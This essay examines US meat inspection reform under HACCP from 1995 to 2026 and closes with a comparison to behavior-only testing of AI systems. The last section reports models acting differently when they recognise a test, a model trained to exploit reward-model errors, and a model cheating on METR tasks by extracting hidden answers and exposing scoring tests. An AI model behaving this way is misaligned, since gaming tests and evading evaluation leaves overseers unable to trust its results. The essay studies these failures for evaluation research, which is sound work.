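- **The market doesn't punish contamination.** Shoppers can't see bacteria, and a person who falls ill usually can't tell which food was to blame. Restaurants and shops therefore lose little by selling contaminated meat, and they put little pressure on their suppliers.
- **The law didn't punish it either.** With few exceptions, such as the new policy on ground beef, no rule required a company to reduce the pathogens on raw meat.
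- **Permanent inspectors made companies careless.** Some managers assumed that they could carry on with anything the inspector had not noticed or specifically forbidden. Inspectors spent much of their time bringing repeat offenders back into line, which left less for everyone else.
- **So the government should set a result and hold the company to it.** The company would choose its own methods, which would give it a reason to look for better ones.

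This is a better argument than the one for the streamlined systems because it explains why companies would not control bacteria on their own. The third point is the weakest because FSIS gave no count of how many companies behaved this way. It is still believable, and Schuller reported that inspectors sometimes organized "bucket brigades" to clear filth out of the worst slaughterhouses.

### The proposal and the final rule

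FSIS published its proposal on February 3, 1995, and the final rule on July 25, 1996. Both required every plant to have a HACCP plan and written sanitation procedures, but their other requirements differed.

| | 1995 proposal | 1996 rule |
|---|---|---|
| HACCP plan | Required, phased in over 1 to 3 years | Required, from January 1998 for the largest plants to January 2000 for the smallest |
| Antimicrobial treatment of carcasses | At least one before chilling | Left to the company |
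| Cooling of red meat carcasses | Fixed times and temperatures | Left to the company |
| Testing for Salmonella | By the company, one sample a day per species or ground product | By FSIS |
| Testing for generic E. coli | None | By the company, at a rate based on output |
| Government inspection of every carcass | Kept | Kept |

Companies had told FSIS that a compulsory rinse or cooling rate contradicted the principle that they should design their own controls. FSIS agreed, and decided not to impose any measure it didn't expect to keep once HACCP was running. But it also took over the Salmonella tests. Companies therefore gained more freedom over their methods but lost control of the most important measurement, which is sensible if the aim is to judge them by results.

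FSIS also became more definite about its inspectors in 1995, when it wrote that inspecting products and practices would remain central to its program. Inspectors would also review companies' records, watch the process and take samples. FSIS asked how inspectors could confirm that company employees, if they ever took over some of this work, did it as rigorously as government inspectors, but it didn't answer the question.

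In 1996, the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) wrote that inspectors would have fewer tasks so they could concentrate on the greatest risks in each plant. They would stop approving companies' production decisions. Previously, a plant needed the agency's approval even for its blueprints and equipment. FSIS also expected to retrain and redeploy employees as it paid more attention to transport, shops and restaurants.

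Both documents left the inspection of each carcass in place because the law required it. Thomas Billy, second-in-command at FSIS, told Krizner in *Science Is Golden* that the agency could not stop "even if we wanted to". Taylor said at the time that the proposal was "not about reducing the number of inspectors".

The meat industry had promoted HACCP for years as a replacement for carcass inspection, and it was annoyed that it would now get both. In mid-1995, several trade groups endorsed an amendment to USDA's budget from Representative James Walsh of New York. Insiders thought the amendment had killed the reform, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Slows Inspection Reform*. "They asked for this change and they got it," Carol Tucker Foreman, a consumer advocate and former USDA official, said of the industry to the newspaper. FSIS held six more public meetings that September and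 finished the rule the following summer.

President Clinton announced the new inspection rules in a radio address on July 6, 1996. He complained that inspectors were still checking meat by look, touch and smell, and said his administration had completely revamped the system. The rules added a great deal to the system, but inspectors continued to examine every carcass that way.

### Which reason came first

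USDA's reformers wanted to change inspection to save money, keep up with faster production, and prevent illness. Preventing illness came last. Cost was the reason for the 1976 study, and the consultants were told that cheaper inspection must not harm health. FSIS's own account of the following years emphasizes the industry's growth and speed, and is especially credible because it doesn't flatter the agency.

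By 1995, illness had become the main concern. The proposal did not change the number of inspectors and imposed new costs on companies, which a plan to help the industry is unlikely to have done. FSIS estimated those costs at $2 billion over 20 years and the health benefits at $6 billion to $24 billion. The agency still aimed to improve productivity, but this came last among the five criteria it used to compare its options. Saving money also remained a concern, since FSIS said in the final rule that it needed to make better use of its resources.

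In 1978, the agency said inspectors could examine carcasses less because the examination did little for health. In 1995, it used the same weakness in inspection, that inspectors could not detect bacteria, to explain why companies had to do more. People who had spent 15 years fighting the first argument had some reason to be wary of the second.

The health case also depended on FSIS's forecast that minimizing contamination in plants would cut illness from Salmonella, Campylobacter, Listeria and E. coli O157:H7 on meat and poultry by 90 percent. In 2019, Taylor told Pew Charitable Trusts that E. coli O157:H7 illnesses from ground beef had fallen significantly, but that Salmonella cases were about as common as in 1996–98, which he called his "major disappointment". He thought better detection of illness and changes in diet might explain part of the Salmonella result, but he also called the first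 Salmonella standards weak.

### The charge of abdication

Consumer groups had not supported the streamlined systems, but in the 1990s they supported HACCP as an addition to existing inspection. The Center for Science in the Public Interest and its allies warned that HACCP's power to prevent contamination of raw food "remains more theoretical than proven". The warning was accurate, because HACCP had earned its reputation on foods that companies could cook.

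They also thought that FSIS was letting companies police themselves. They asked the agency to approve each HACCP plan before a company used it, and to protect employees who reported violations. FSIS refused both requests. It said that approving plans would blur responsibility again, and that the law gave it no power to protect whistleblowers, although it promised to keep their names confidential. The first refusal follows from Taylor's argument, but the second left a gap, because a worker whose job depends on the company may be the only person who knows that its records are false.

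Inspectors made similar complaints. In September 1995, 75 of them described conditions in their plants to the Government Accountability Project, which published a report that November. According to Schuller, the report described meat that had fallen on the floor and gone back on the line unrinsed, and companies that had falsified records. The inspectors had an interest in showing that plants needed them. But if even a few companies falsified records while inspectors were watching the line, a system that relied more on records would need good checks on them.

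The reformers replied that the government was not abdicating its job by making companies responsible for controlling bacteria. Inspectors had never done this, and nobody had required companies to do it, so consumers lost no protection.

This argument is convincing for bacteria, though Taylor overstated how little responsibility companies had borne before. As Schuller pointed out, a Pennsylvania court ruled in 1915 that government inspection did not free a meatpacker from paying damages to people its meat harmed. Companies were liable when victims could trace their illness to its source, and one girl received $15.6 million after the Jack in the Box outbreak. But few victims can trace their illness, so the threat of lawsuits could not replace a rule.

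The reply does not cover the rest of the inspectors' job. A company's new duty to control Salmonella, for example, is no reason for it to take over the search for septicemia. FSIS seemed to accept this in 1995, when it wrote that any model of inspection would have to keep diseased animals out of the food supply and remove defects such as fecal contamination.

Many inspectors found the limited change of 1996 hard to accept. John Linville was in charge of inspection at an Alabama poultry plant when the rule took effect, and later directed the FSIS staff who write inspectors' instructions. He told Connolly, in *Reflecting on 25 Years of PR/HACCP*, that "letting the system work" had been "a tough pill to swallow" in the field, although he now couldn't imagine going back. The industry wanted to go further, and Krizner reported in 1995 that it was expected to lobby Congress to let plant employees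 inspect carcasses in place of government inspectors.

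## Whether the evidence justified a smaller role for inspectors

The evidence justified changing what inspectors do, but gave little support for employing fewer of them. Hardly anyone had tested whether company employees would judge carcasses as carefully as government inspectors, and neither of the two main American studies could settle the question.

### Four claims about inspection by the senses

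Critics who call inspection by sight, touch and smell outdated may mean that it is insufficient, unnecessary or harmful, or that company employees could do it equally well. These claims need different evidence and have different implications for government staff.

The best-supported claim is that inspection by the senses is insufficient. Inspectors can't detect Salmonella on a healthy-looking animal, and about a third of the chickens from federally inspected plants carried it in surveys around 1980. This shows that the government needs other methods as well, but not that it needs fewer inspectors. If anything, the claim implies more government staff, because somebody has to take samples and check companies' records.

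Only some of the inspection is unnecessary. In Australia, where cattle no longer have tuberculosis, most visible abnormalities are harmless to eat. Inspectors still keep animals with blood poisoning out of the food supply and help officials find infected herds, and the law also requires them to remove meat that is safe but unwholesome. Quicker or fewer checks are therefore reasonable for young animals from healthy herds, but less reasonable for old dairy cows or in countries where tuberculosis persists.

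There is reasonable evidence that one technique, cutting the lymph nodes of pigs, causes harm, and much less evidence that the others do. The remedy is to stop cutting, which a government can do without removing any inspectors, as the European Union did in 2014.

The claim with the least evidence is that company employees can do inspectors' work equally well. The government can safely stop having inspectors check every bird for disease only if the checks are unnecessary or company employees will do them properly. Proof that inspectors can't see bacteria doesn't establish either condition.

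### The case for fewer carcass checks

Inspecting every bird takes more inspectors as Americans eat more chicken. Federal inspectors examined 8.4 billion birds in 1999, according to congressional testimony cited in *Is America's Meat Fit to Eat?* (Nestor and Hauter, 2000). At two seconds per bird, the rate GAO calculated for 1991, that work would have occupied about 2,200 inspectors.

Reformers would rather use some of that time for work that affects bacteria. FSIS distinguishes *on-line* inspectors, who examine carcasses, from *off-line* inspectors, who check sanitation, take samples and review the company's records. Suppose a line runs at 91 birds a minute with three on-line inspectors, and FSIS moves one of them off-line. That inspector then has eight hours a day to check the plant's gutting machines, chillers and records. The other two have 1.3 seconds per bird instead of 2, so they will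 probably miss more diseased birds.

The line handles about 43,700 birds in eight hours. If 1 percent have a visible disease and the share that inspectors find drops from 80 to 70 percent, about 44 more diseased birds reach the shops each day. If the off-line work lowers the share of birds with Salmonella by just one percentage point, 437 fewer contaminated birds reach the shops. On these invented figures the change looks good, since most visible defects are harmless. It would be a bad change if the off-line work had no effect on Salmonella.

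Reformers could also have inspectors do fewer but better checks. The 1987 Academy committee wanted inspectors to examine a random sample of birds thoroughly, so the government would still have judged some carcasses.

### The case for keeping inspectors and adding tests

Most defenders of traditional inspection accepted that it could not find bacteria, and wanted testing added to it. In July 1999, the Government Accountability Project sent a survey to about 2,340 federal inspectors in plants that had adopted HACCP, and 451 replied. Nestor and Hauter reported that 342 of the 415 who answered the question favored HACCP as an addition to continuous inspection, but only 34 of 423 supported it as a substitute.

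An inspector who is in the plant all day sees how it normally runs, whereas FSIS takes at most five Salmonella samples a month from a poultry plant. An inspector can also stop a line as soon as a machine starts tearing guts, while laboratory results take days. Since the Supreme Beef ruling, FSIS can't suspend a plant just for failing the Salmonella standard, so the power to stop the line is harder to replace with testing.

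Many of the inspectors who replied thought HACCP had already weakened this power. Of 327 who answered, 210 said they had let through contamination they would have acted on under the old system, and nearly all of those said this happened daily or weekly. Supervisors had told inspectors to "let the system work", which meant waiting to see whether the company's controls caught the problem. But 204 of 362 inspectors had found contamination for which the plant had no critical control point.

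Government inspectors are also independent of the company. A worker who stops the line costs the employer money and may be punished for it. In the survey, 376 of 432 inspectors said company employees had secretly asked them for help because they feared their supervisors. According to Nestor and Hauter, USDA's inspector general reported similar weaknesses in June 2000. Plants could limit government oversight by naming fewer critical control points, and some had named none for a process. An investigation in Florida found that someone had tampered with poorly secured samples, so tests don't remove the need for a trustworthy person in the plant.

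Inspectors can deter violations as well as catch them. Suppose a company saves $1,000 by skipping a cleaning but loses $20,000 in delayed production if an inspector notices. Skipping is profitable, on average, if the chance that the inspector notices is below 5 percent. An inspector who visits on one random working day in 22 has at most a 4.5 percent chance of noticing, while one who is there every day could easily exceed 5 percent. Deterrence works for dirty equipment and missing temperature checks, but not for Salmonella, which the inspector can't see.

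The survey is weak evidence of how common these problems were. The inspectors' union distributed it, only about a fifth of the inspectors replied, and those with grievances were probably more likely to reply. Nobody verified the incidents. But even if no other inspector had let contamination pass in this way, the 210 who said they had would make up 9 percent of everyone surveyed.

These are better arguments for having inspectors in the plant than for having them look at every carcass. An inspector free to walk around can notice a dirty machine or talk to a worried employee more easily than one who has to judge a bird every two seconds. The exception is condemning whole animals, which costs the company money each time, so there is a good reason to leave that decision to someone the company doesn't employ.

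### The trial in eight chicken plants

In the late 1990s, FSIS began testing a smaller role for inspectors in its HACCP-based inspection models project. Company employees in volunteer plants sorted the carcasses, and government inspectors oversaw their work. About 29 plants had joined by 2000.

*Traditional versus hazard analysis and critical control point-based inspection* (2001), published in the Journal of Food Protection, covers the first eight plants, which all slaughtered young chickens. In each plant, researchers measured bacteria and the defects that people can see, smell or feel, first under traditional inspection and again under the new system. They asked whether the plants did at least as well after the change, and concluded that the new system was "equivalent and in some ways superior".

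The design was sensible in some respects. Comparing each plant with itself removes many of the differences between plants, and measuring visible defects as well as bacteria covers both of the inspectors' jobs. The study is the most direct American evidence that the substitution can work.

The comparison had no control group of plants that kept traditional inspection throughout, and Salmonella was probably falling everywhere. The national survey behind the 1996 rule found it on 20 percent of broilers, while FSIS's routine tests found it on 12.2 percent between 1998 and 2005. The sampling differed, but plants were also adopting HACCP plans in those years. A plant that changed its inspection system at the same time could have improved for reasons unrelated to that change.

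The plants had also volunteered, and their managers knew that FSIS was watching the results. A company that wants a new system to succeed has a strong reason to sort carefully during the trial. It might sort less carefully ten years later, and a reluctant company might not sort carefully at all.

The American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), the inspectors' union, challenged the project in court. In *AFGE v. Glickman* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the meat and poultry acts require government inspectors to inspect the carcasses themselves, not just watch company employees do it.

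FSIS then put a government inspector back at a fixed position on each line, and the court accepted this version in 2002. The revised project therefore tested company sorting followed by a government check, not company sorting alone.

### FSIS's 2008 risk assessment

FSIS next tried to estimate what inspectors could achieve if they left the line. Its 2008 risk assessment matched inspection records from 154 chicken plants with their Salmonella rates, using 2,395 monthly observations from 2003–2005. FSIS used logistic regression with about 34 factors to estimate how the odds of finding Salmonella changed with each factor while the others stayed fixed.

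FSIS estimated that Salmonella from young chickens caused about 424,000 illnesses a year. It started with the 14.4 infections per 100,000 people that laboratories had confirmed in 2003, or about 42,000 nationwide, and multiplied by 38 to allow for unreported cases. It then took the 95 percent that it attributed to food, the third of those that it attributed to poultry, and the 84 percent of those that it attributed to young chickens. Next, FSIS estimated how many of these illnesses would be prevented if inspectors did more off-line work. It called a check "unscheduled" if inspectors added it to their assigned tasks and "unperformed" if they skipped an assigned one.

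| Change in off-line work | Average illnesses avoided per year | Share of the 424,000 | Model runs in which illnesses fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% more unscheduled sampling | 19,780 | 4.7% | Over 95% |
| 75% fewer unperformed sanitation checks | 8,592 | 2.0% | Over 95% |
| 50% more unscheduled sanitation checks | 7,573 | 1.8% | Over 95% |
| 75% fewer unperformed sampling tasks | 5,482 | 1.3% | Just under 85% |
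| 75% fewer unperformed HACCP checks | 2,060 | 0.5% | Over 70% |

FSIS concluded that moving some inspectors off-line and replacing them with company employees could reduce Salmonella more effectively. Even the largest predicted benefit is modest, at under 5 percent of illnesses from chicken, and FSIS put the plausible range for those illnesses at about 251,000 to 646,000. FSIS also reported its certainty inconsistently. The figures in its conclusions, 85 percent for fewer unperformed sanitation checks and 70 percent for fewer unperformed sampling tasks, are both lower than those in its results.

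The bigger problem is that every row in the table adds off-line work, and none removes an inspector from the line. FSIS would have predicted the same benefits if it had hired extra off-line inspectors and left the others where they were. It also assumed that the new system would affect health only through the reassignment of inspectors, although the same proposal would have abolished maximum line speeds. And because FSIS counted only Salmonella, its results would have been the same if company employees had passed birds with blood poisoning.

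### What the reviewers found

Independent reviewers had examined an earlier draft in 2006, which used data from only 20 plants over one year and considered one factor at a time. According to FSIS's *Reply to Peer Review Comments* (2008), one set of reviewers reran the model and found that R², the share of the variation in the results that a factor accounts for, ranged from 0.03 to 0.16. The number of on-line inspectors accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in how much Salmonella rates changed during chilling.

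The reviewers concluded that FSIS should not use the results to predict the effects of different staffing. They were right about the draft, because with 20 plants a factor needs an R² of about 0.20 to be statistically significant at the usual level, and none of these factors reached that. The draft's predictions were also inconsistent. It predicted an 80 percent chance that Salmonella would fall with fewer on-line inspectors and a 70 percent chance that it would fall with more off-line inspectors, but most simulations showed no significant change when the ratio of on-line to off-line inspectors fell.

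FSIS replied that if inspectors' assignments had no relationship to bacteria, moving inspectors would not increase contamination. A study of 20 plants can't establish this, because it could easily miss a real effect. And if assignments had no relationship to bacteria, moving inspectors would not reduce contamination either, which was the main reason for moving them.

The agency then redid the analysis with monthly data from 154 plants, considering many factors at once. This answered the objections about sample size and single factors, so critics can't fairly cite the low R² values against the 2008 version. Other objections are harder to answer with more data of the same kind. The reviewers pointed out that many of the factors move together, which makes it hard to attribute an effect to any one of them, and that birds often arrive already contaminated. FSIS did not expect to have samples from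 an earlier point on the line until later in 2008.

### Why the correlation can't settle it

Suppose 50 chicken plants have modern equipment, three off-line inspectors each and Salmonella on 10 percent of their birds. Another 50 have old plucking machines, one off-line inspector each and Salmonella on 20 percent. The plants with more off-line inspectors have half the Salmonella rate. But if the equipment caused the whole difference, sending two more inspectors to an old plant would not lower its rate.

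A regression can correct for the age of the machines if somebody recorded it, but not for things nobody recorded, such as how well a manager trains the staff. About 13 percent of the monthly observations came from plants that had volunteered for FSIS's pilot project, which moved inspectors off-line. If companies with good hygiene were keener to volunteer, off-line inspectors would appear more effective than they were.

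The bias could also run the other way. If inspectors do extra checks mainly in plants where they see trouble, those checks will be associated with dirty plants and look less useful than they are.

The sampling result is a good reason for caution. Taking a sample doesn't remove bacteria from a chicken, yet extra sampling had the largest predicted benefit. Companies may take more care when inspectors test more often, which would support the reformers' case. Or inspectors may have time for extra sampling only in plants that run smoothly. These explanations lead to opposite advice about staffing, and the data can't distinguish them.

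FSIS could have tested the change much better with the plants that volunteered for the pilot. It could have randomly chosen half of them to switch immediately and half to switch a year later, then compared Salmonella in the two groups over the same months. Independent veterinarians could also have re-examined some of the birds that each system passed, to see whether company employees let through more diseased birds.

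### Slaughter workers and pleurisy

The best evidence that company workers can recognize disease comes from Australian pig plants. As part of the Australian review, official inspectors and experienced workers who removed the chest organs checked the same carcasses for pleurisy. Pointon and colleagues reported that the workers detected it with a sensitivity of 90 percent.

That is close to the 92 percent that regular inspectors achieved for respiratory disorders in the Danish study, although the two studies used different measures. Workers with the right experience can evidently be good at recognizing an obvious condition.

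Pleurisy doesn't endanger consumers, and the company benefits from finding it because fewer carcasses have to wait for trimming if workers strip off part of the affected lining early. With blood poisoning, the company loses the whole animal, so a worker who reports every case of pleurisy may hesitate to report blood poisoning if the supervisor is counting condemned carcasses.

The Australian plants also kept their official inspectors. The workers left the stripped lining hanging on the carcass so that an inspector could see it when making the final decision. If the workers missed 10 of 100 cases, an inspector still had a chance to find them. The finding therefore supports dividing the work between workers and inspectors more than it supports replacing the inspectors.

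### Who wanted what

By the late 1990s, the main groups broadly accepted HACCP in some form and mostly disagreed about what should happen to the inspectors. FSIS wanted to move some of them off the line, and argued in 2008 that this would let it use its staff where plants posed the most risk. Many companies wanted a larger reduction in the government's role. According to the Consumer Federation of America's *The Promise and Problems of HACCP*, some saw HACCP as a way to reduce government inspection and expected less frequent oversight in return for good process control. Industry representatives had argued that FSIS should assume a company's HACCP plan was valid.

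The inspectors' union, whose members had jobs at stake, fought company sorting in court. Public Citizen, a consumer group that published the survey report with the Government Accountability Project, said USDA had let the industry use HACCP as an "honor system". Like most of the inspectors surveyed, it objected to replacing continuous inspection with HACCP, not to HACCP itself.

The Consumer Federation of America put more weight on standards and testing. It reported that consumer groups had tentatively supported HACCP because FSIS assured them that the limits on pathogens would be strong and regularly updated. It credited the 1996 rule with some of the decline in illness up to 2001, but found little progress afterwards.

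Cost was not an overwhelming reason to choose between inspectors and process control. USDA economists cited by the Consumer Federation of America found that the 1996 rule added about 0.4 cents a pound to the cost of producing poultry. According to the Meat and Poultry Dialogue Group's *Recommendations to Modernize the Meat and Poultry Oversight System*, federal inspection cost taxpayers about $1 billion a year, which is roughly $3 per American. The country could afford both, though Congress might not agree to pay for both.

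The Dialogue Group, convened by the Pew Charitable Trusts and the meat company Cargill, came closest to a compromise. Its members, who met from April 2015 to the end of 2016, included companies, consumer advocates, scientists and a labor union. They wanted Congress to create two kinds of slaughter inspector. "Gatekeeper" inspectors would keep unfit animals out of the food supply, while plant inspectors would verify that the company controlled contamination. The group also wanted the nature and frequency of inspection to depend on the risk to health, and it called for legal protection for employees who report violations.

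This fits the evidence better than the other positions. It keeps the decision with the government where the company's interests conflict most with the consumer's, and it gives other inspectors time for work that might reduce bacteria. But if frequency is based on risk, much still depends on how many gatekeepers the government employs and how many animals each one sees.

### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

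FSIS has continued to move sorting to companies. Under its New Poultry Inspection System, which plants can choose to join, company employees sort the birds and one government inspector then looks at each carcass. FSIS's *Modernization of Swine Slaughter Inspection* (2019) set up a similar optional system for pigs, which the agency described as protecting health "at least" as well as existing inspection. The rule also removed the limit on line speed for plants that joined. In 2021, a federal court struck down that part because FSIS had not considered worker safety.

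In March 2025, USDA announced that it would let plants run faster. Buyouts and a hiring freeze have cut FSIS's staff since the change of administration that January, and the government has taken steps to cancel many inspectors' union contracts, according to Truthout's *Trump's Biggest Inaugural Donor Won Policy Changes That May Be Harming Workers*.

The formal proposals followed in February 2026. FSIS's *Maximum Line Speed Under the New Swine Slaughter Inspection System* (2026) would let pig plants in the newer system set their own speeds, as long as they maintain process control. FSIS defines process control as a food safety system that performs as intended to "consistently control hazards". Inspectors could slow the line if they thought a plant had lost process control, or if they could not inspect each carcass properly in the time available.

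A companion proposal would raise the limit for young chickens in the newer poultry system from 140 to 175 birds a minute, and for turkeys from 55 to 60, according to The New Lede's *USDA seeks higher slaughterhouse line speeds*. At 175 birds a minute, the government inspector would have about a third of a second for each chicken. Company employees would already have removed the birds they judged diseased, but an inspector seems unlikely to catch their mistakes reliably in that time. Food Engineering's *USDA Considers Proposals to Update Line Speed Rules* (2026) noted that the proposal would tie the maximum speed to the time an inspector needs to inspect effectively. If FSIS applied that requirement strictly, lines could well become slower.

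USDA defended the changes mainly as a way to lower food prices, and said inspectors would keep full oversight and the power to slow or stop the line. In *USDA FSIS Line Speed Rules will Improve Affordability of Pork and Poultry*, the Meat Institute welcomed the changes because they would let companies invest and increase production. An attorney for Food & Water Watch, an advocacy group, told The New Lede that the plants needed more oversight, not less.

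The Consumer Federation of America's *SFC Comments on Swine Line Speed rule* (2026) raised a different objection, that the 2019 rule had ended the Salmonella standard for whole pig carcasses and let plants choose which microbes to test for. Reformers had argued since the 1990s that the government could look at carcasses less closely because it would test for microbes. In pig slaughter, FSIS dropped the carcass standard while giving companies more of the sorting.

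The May 2026 rule that ended routine cutting of pigs also changed the staffing table for plants under traditional inspection. FSIS said this would give it more flexibility in assigning inspectors. The evidence that cutting can spread bacteria is a good reason to stop cutting, but it has no bearing on how many inspectors should look at the pigs.

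## The comparison with testing AI systems only by their behavior

Behavior-only testing means judging an AI system by its outputs, without examining its internal workings or how its developer trained it. One objection is that a dangerous model may give harmless answers, as a contaminated carcass may look clean. This resembles the first two steps of the argument against inspecting meat by the senses. Researchers have good evidence that dangerous models can give harmless answers, but they have no equivalent of the Salmonella culture, so the later steps of the argument are weaker for AI than for meat.

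### How a behavior-only test works

Suppose a company wants to know whether its coding assistant ever sabotages the work people give it. Testers write 500 programming tasks that each offer a chance to cheat, such as by deleting a check that the program keeps failing. They run the assistant on every task, read its output and count the cases of sabotage.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls this *black-box access*, because the tester chooses the inputs and sees only the outputs. With *white-box access*, an auditor can also examine the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its internal activity. *Outside-the-box access* covers the training data, the documentation and the developer's own test results. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading models had worked mostly with black-box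 access.

If the assistant sabotages none of the 500 tasks, the testers can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 0.6 percent. Over a million real tasks, that would still allow up to about 6,000 acts of sabotage. As with negative samples from a batch of beef, a larger sample makes the result more informative. But the calculation also assumes that the test tasks are a random sample of real work and that the assistant treats them like real work, and more testing won't make either assumption true.

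### Earlier comparisons between AI and food

Coglianese and Lazer (2003) used food safety in *Management-Based Regulation* as one example of rules that require companies to plan for hazards but let them choose the methods. Coglianese and Crum (2025) proposed the same approach for AI in *Leashes, not guardrails* and named HACCP as a precedent. An AI company would identify possible harms, write procedures to control them, keep records and perhaps open its plan to outside auditors. Like FSIS in 1996, they argued that rigid rules would hold back new technology. They cited a study that credited HACCP with reducing foodborne illness, although Michael Taylor, who brought in the American rule, was disappointed by its effect on Salmonella.

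Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, described European meat inspection as an example of risk-based regulation, in which regulators can measure the risk by looking for bacteria such as Salmonella. Fry doubted that anyone can calculate the probability and impact of harm from some AI technologies.

Forum AI's *AI Companies Can't Grade Their Own Homework* compares AI companies with the meatpackers of 1906, whose customers couldn't tell safe food from dangerous food by looking at it. Forum AI assesses models for political bias, so it has an interest in the conclusion that companies need outside assessors. It wants those assessors to ask a model thousands of questions and grade the answers. This would remove the companies' conflict of interest, but it would still test models only by their behavior. Congress did much the same in 1906, when it sent independent inspectors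 into the plants to look at carcasses.

None of these authors compares meat inspection by sight, touch and smell with testing AI systems only by their behavior, so the step-by-step comparison below is not theirs.

### What a model's answers may not show

For AI, the first two steps of the argument would be that a model can have a harmful tendency, such as deceiving its users in some circumstances, without its test answers revealing it. The model might behave well only when it recognizes a test.

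In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, reported trying to train two OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from a user. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. By altering that reasoning, the researchers showed that being aware of a test made the models take fewer covert actions and being unaware made them take more. They could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement.

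Other researchers have measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They usually report AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) reports scores above 0.75 across 12 models and 13 benchmarks. It also describes an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts, on which the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of models acting as agents, using tools to carry out tasks.

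The difference between those scores is large. If a model's ratings of tests and real conversations followed bell curves of the same width, a model with an AUROC of 0.75 that mistook 10 percent of real conversations for tests would recognize about 37 percent of the tests. At 0.95, it would recognize about 85 percent. These studies measure whether a model can spot a test when asked, and *EvalDetectBench* leaves open whether models consider unprompted that they might be in a test, or act on it. But according to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus raised the possibility unprompted during a test of finding information in text, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 could often identify the exact purpose of a test for misbehavior when shown a transcript.

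A model that acts on this ability could pass the coding test and still sabotage real tasks. Suppose the assistant sabotages 2 percent of real tasks, recognizes 90 percent of tests, and sabotages none of the tests it recognizes. It would then treat only 50 of the 500 test tasks as real, and the chance that it sabotages none of those is 36 percent. If it recognized no tests, the chance that it sabotaged none of the 500 would be less than 1 in 10,000.

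Testers can also miss a danger because they ask in the wrong form, much as a swab of the brisket misses a smear on the leg. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people have bypassed models' safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats. Such gaps can arise even if a model doesn't recognize that it is being tested, and they are a reason to doubt that one score describes how it will behave in use.

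*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes that developers compare how a model behaves on the same task when it recognizes a test and when the task looks like ordinary use, then claim only what holds despite the difference. For example, if the model refused 99 percent of dangerous requests in obvious tests, the developer could claim that figure only for obvious tests. This is honest, but it leaves people without the figure they most need, the refusal rate in ordinary use.

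### Anthropic's hidden-objective audit

In March 2025, Anthropic published an experiment in which the researchers knew what was hidden in the model, because they had trained it to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The training material described 52 invented errors, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate. The model came to produce whatever it had learned would score well, even when this made its answers worse.

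Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. The three that had its weights and training data identified the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, failed. Any team may have been able to see odd recipes in the answers, but it would have had to work out what connected them to many other small oddities.

This is direct evidence that examining behavior alone can miss a hidden objective, but it comes from only four teams and one model. The unsuccessful team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the comparison can't show which of the two it needed. The team may also have failed because it was less lucky or less skilled.

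The experiments show that models can have dispositions that ordinary tests miss. The meat argument starts from a stronger claim, that the hidden hazards are the main ones. Epidemiologists could trace illnesses to bacteria on meat, but nobody has a comparable record of harm from hidden dispositions in AI. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, still considered the risk of people catastrophically losing control of current models to be limited more by the models' capabilities than by their alignment (roughly, whether they pursue the goals their developers intended).

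### When testers can see the behavior but not interpret it

METR usually measures a model's capability by estimating its *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. But GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it secretly added code to reveal the tests used to score its work. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup, and the time horizon estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts.

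| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same model on the same tasks. METR considered none of them a robust measurement. It concluded, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

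The cheating METR caught was done openly, but it was hard to decide what it implied about the model's ability, because a model that steals the answer may or may not have been able to work it out. A laboratory testing for Salmonella doesn't face this problem. Regulators may argue over how many positive birds to allow, but their choice doesn't change how many tested positive.

### What would correspond to a laboratory culture

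The fourth step of the meat argument depends on laboratories that can find what inspectors miss. A technician warms a sample with nutrients, and Salmonella colonies grow only if the sample contained living cells. Laboratories can estimate the test's error rate by adding a known number of cells to clean samples and checking how often the test finds them. AI researchers have several possible equivalents of this test, but no one has validated any of them to the same standard.

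Further training, or fine-tuning, is perhaps the method most similar to culturing bacteria. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but Casper and colleagues cited studies in which a small amount of further training almost entirely undid these safety measures. An auditor who can fine-tune a model can therefore look for abilities that don't show in its normal answers, much as a lab grows a few cells in a warm medium until they are visible. But a culture can't produce Salmonella from a clean sample, whereas fine-tuning might teach a model something it couldn't do before.

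Auditors can also examine a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal signals, to separate test prompts from ordinary ones in six models. Every probe scored above 0.7 on the AUROC scale at the model's best layer, though choosing the best layer somewhat inflates the score. More importantly, the probes detected a difference between kinds of prompt, not an intention to behave badly. A model's internal signals could differ between the two kinds while its behavior stayed the same.

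Anthropic's experiment is the closest equivalent to adding known cells to a clean sample. Because the company had planted the objective, it could tell which teams were right. But the teams examined only that one model, so the experiment couldn't measure how often auditors would report a hidden objective in a model that has none. The training data also described the errors that the model was learning to exploit. A disposition that developed by accident might leave no such clue and would probably be harder to detect.

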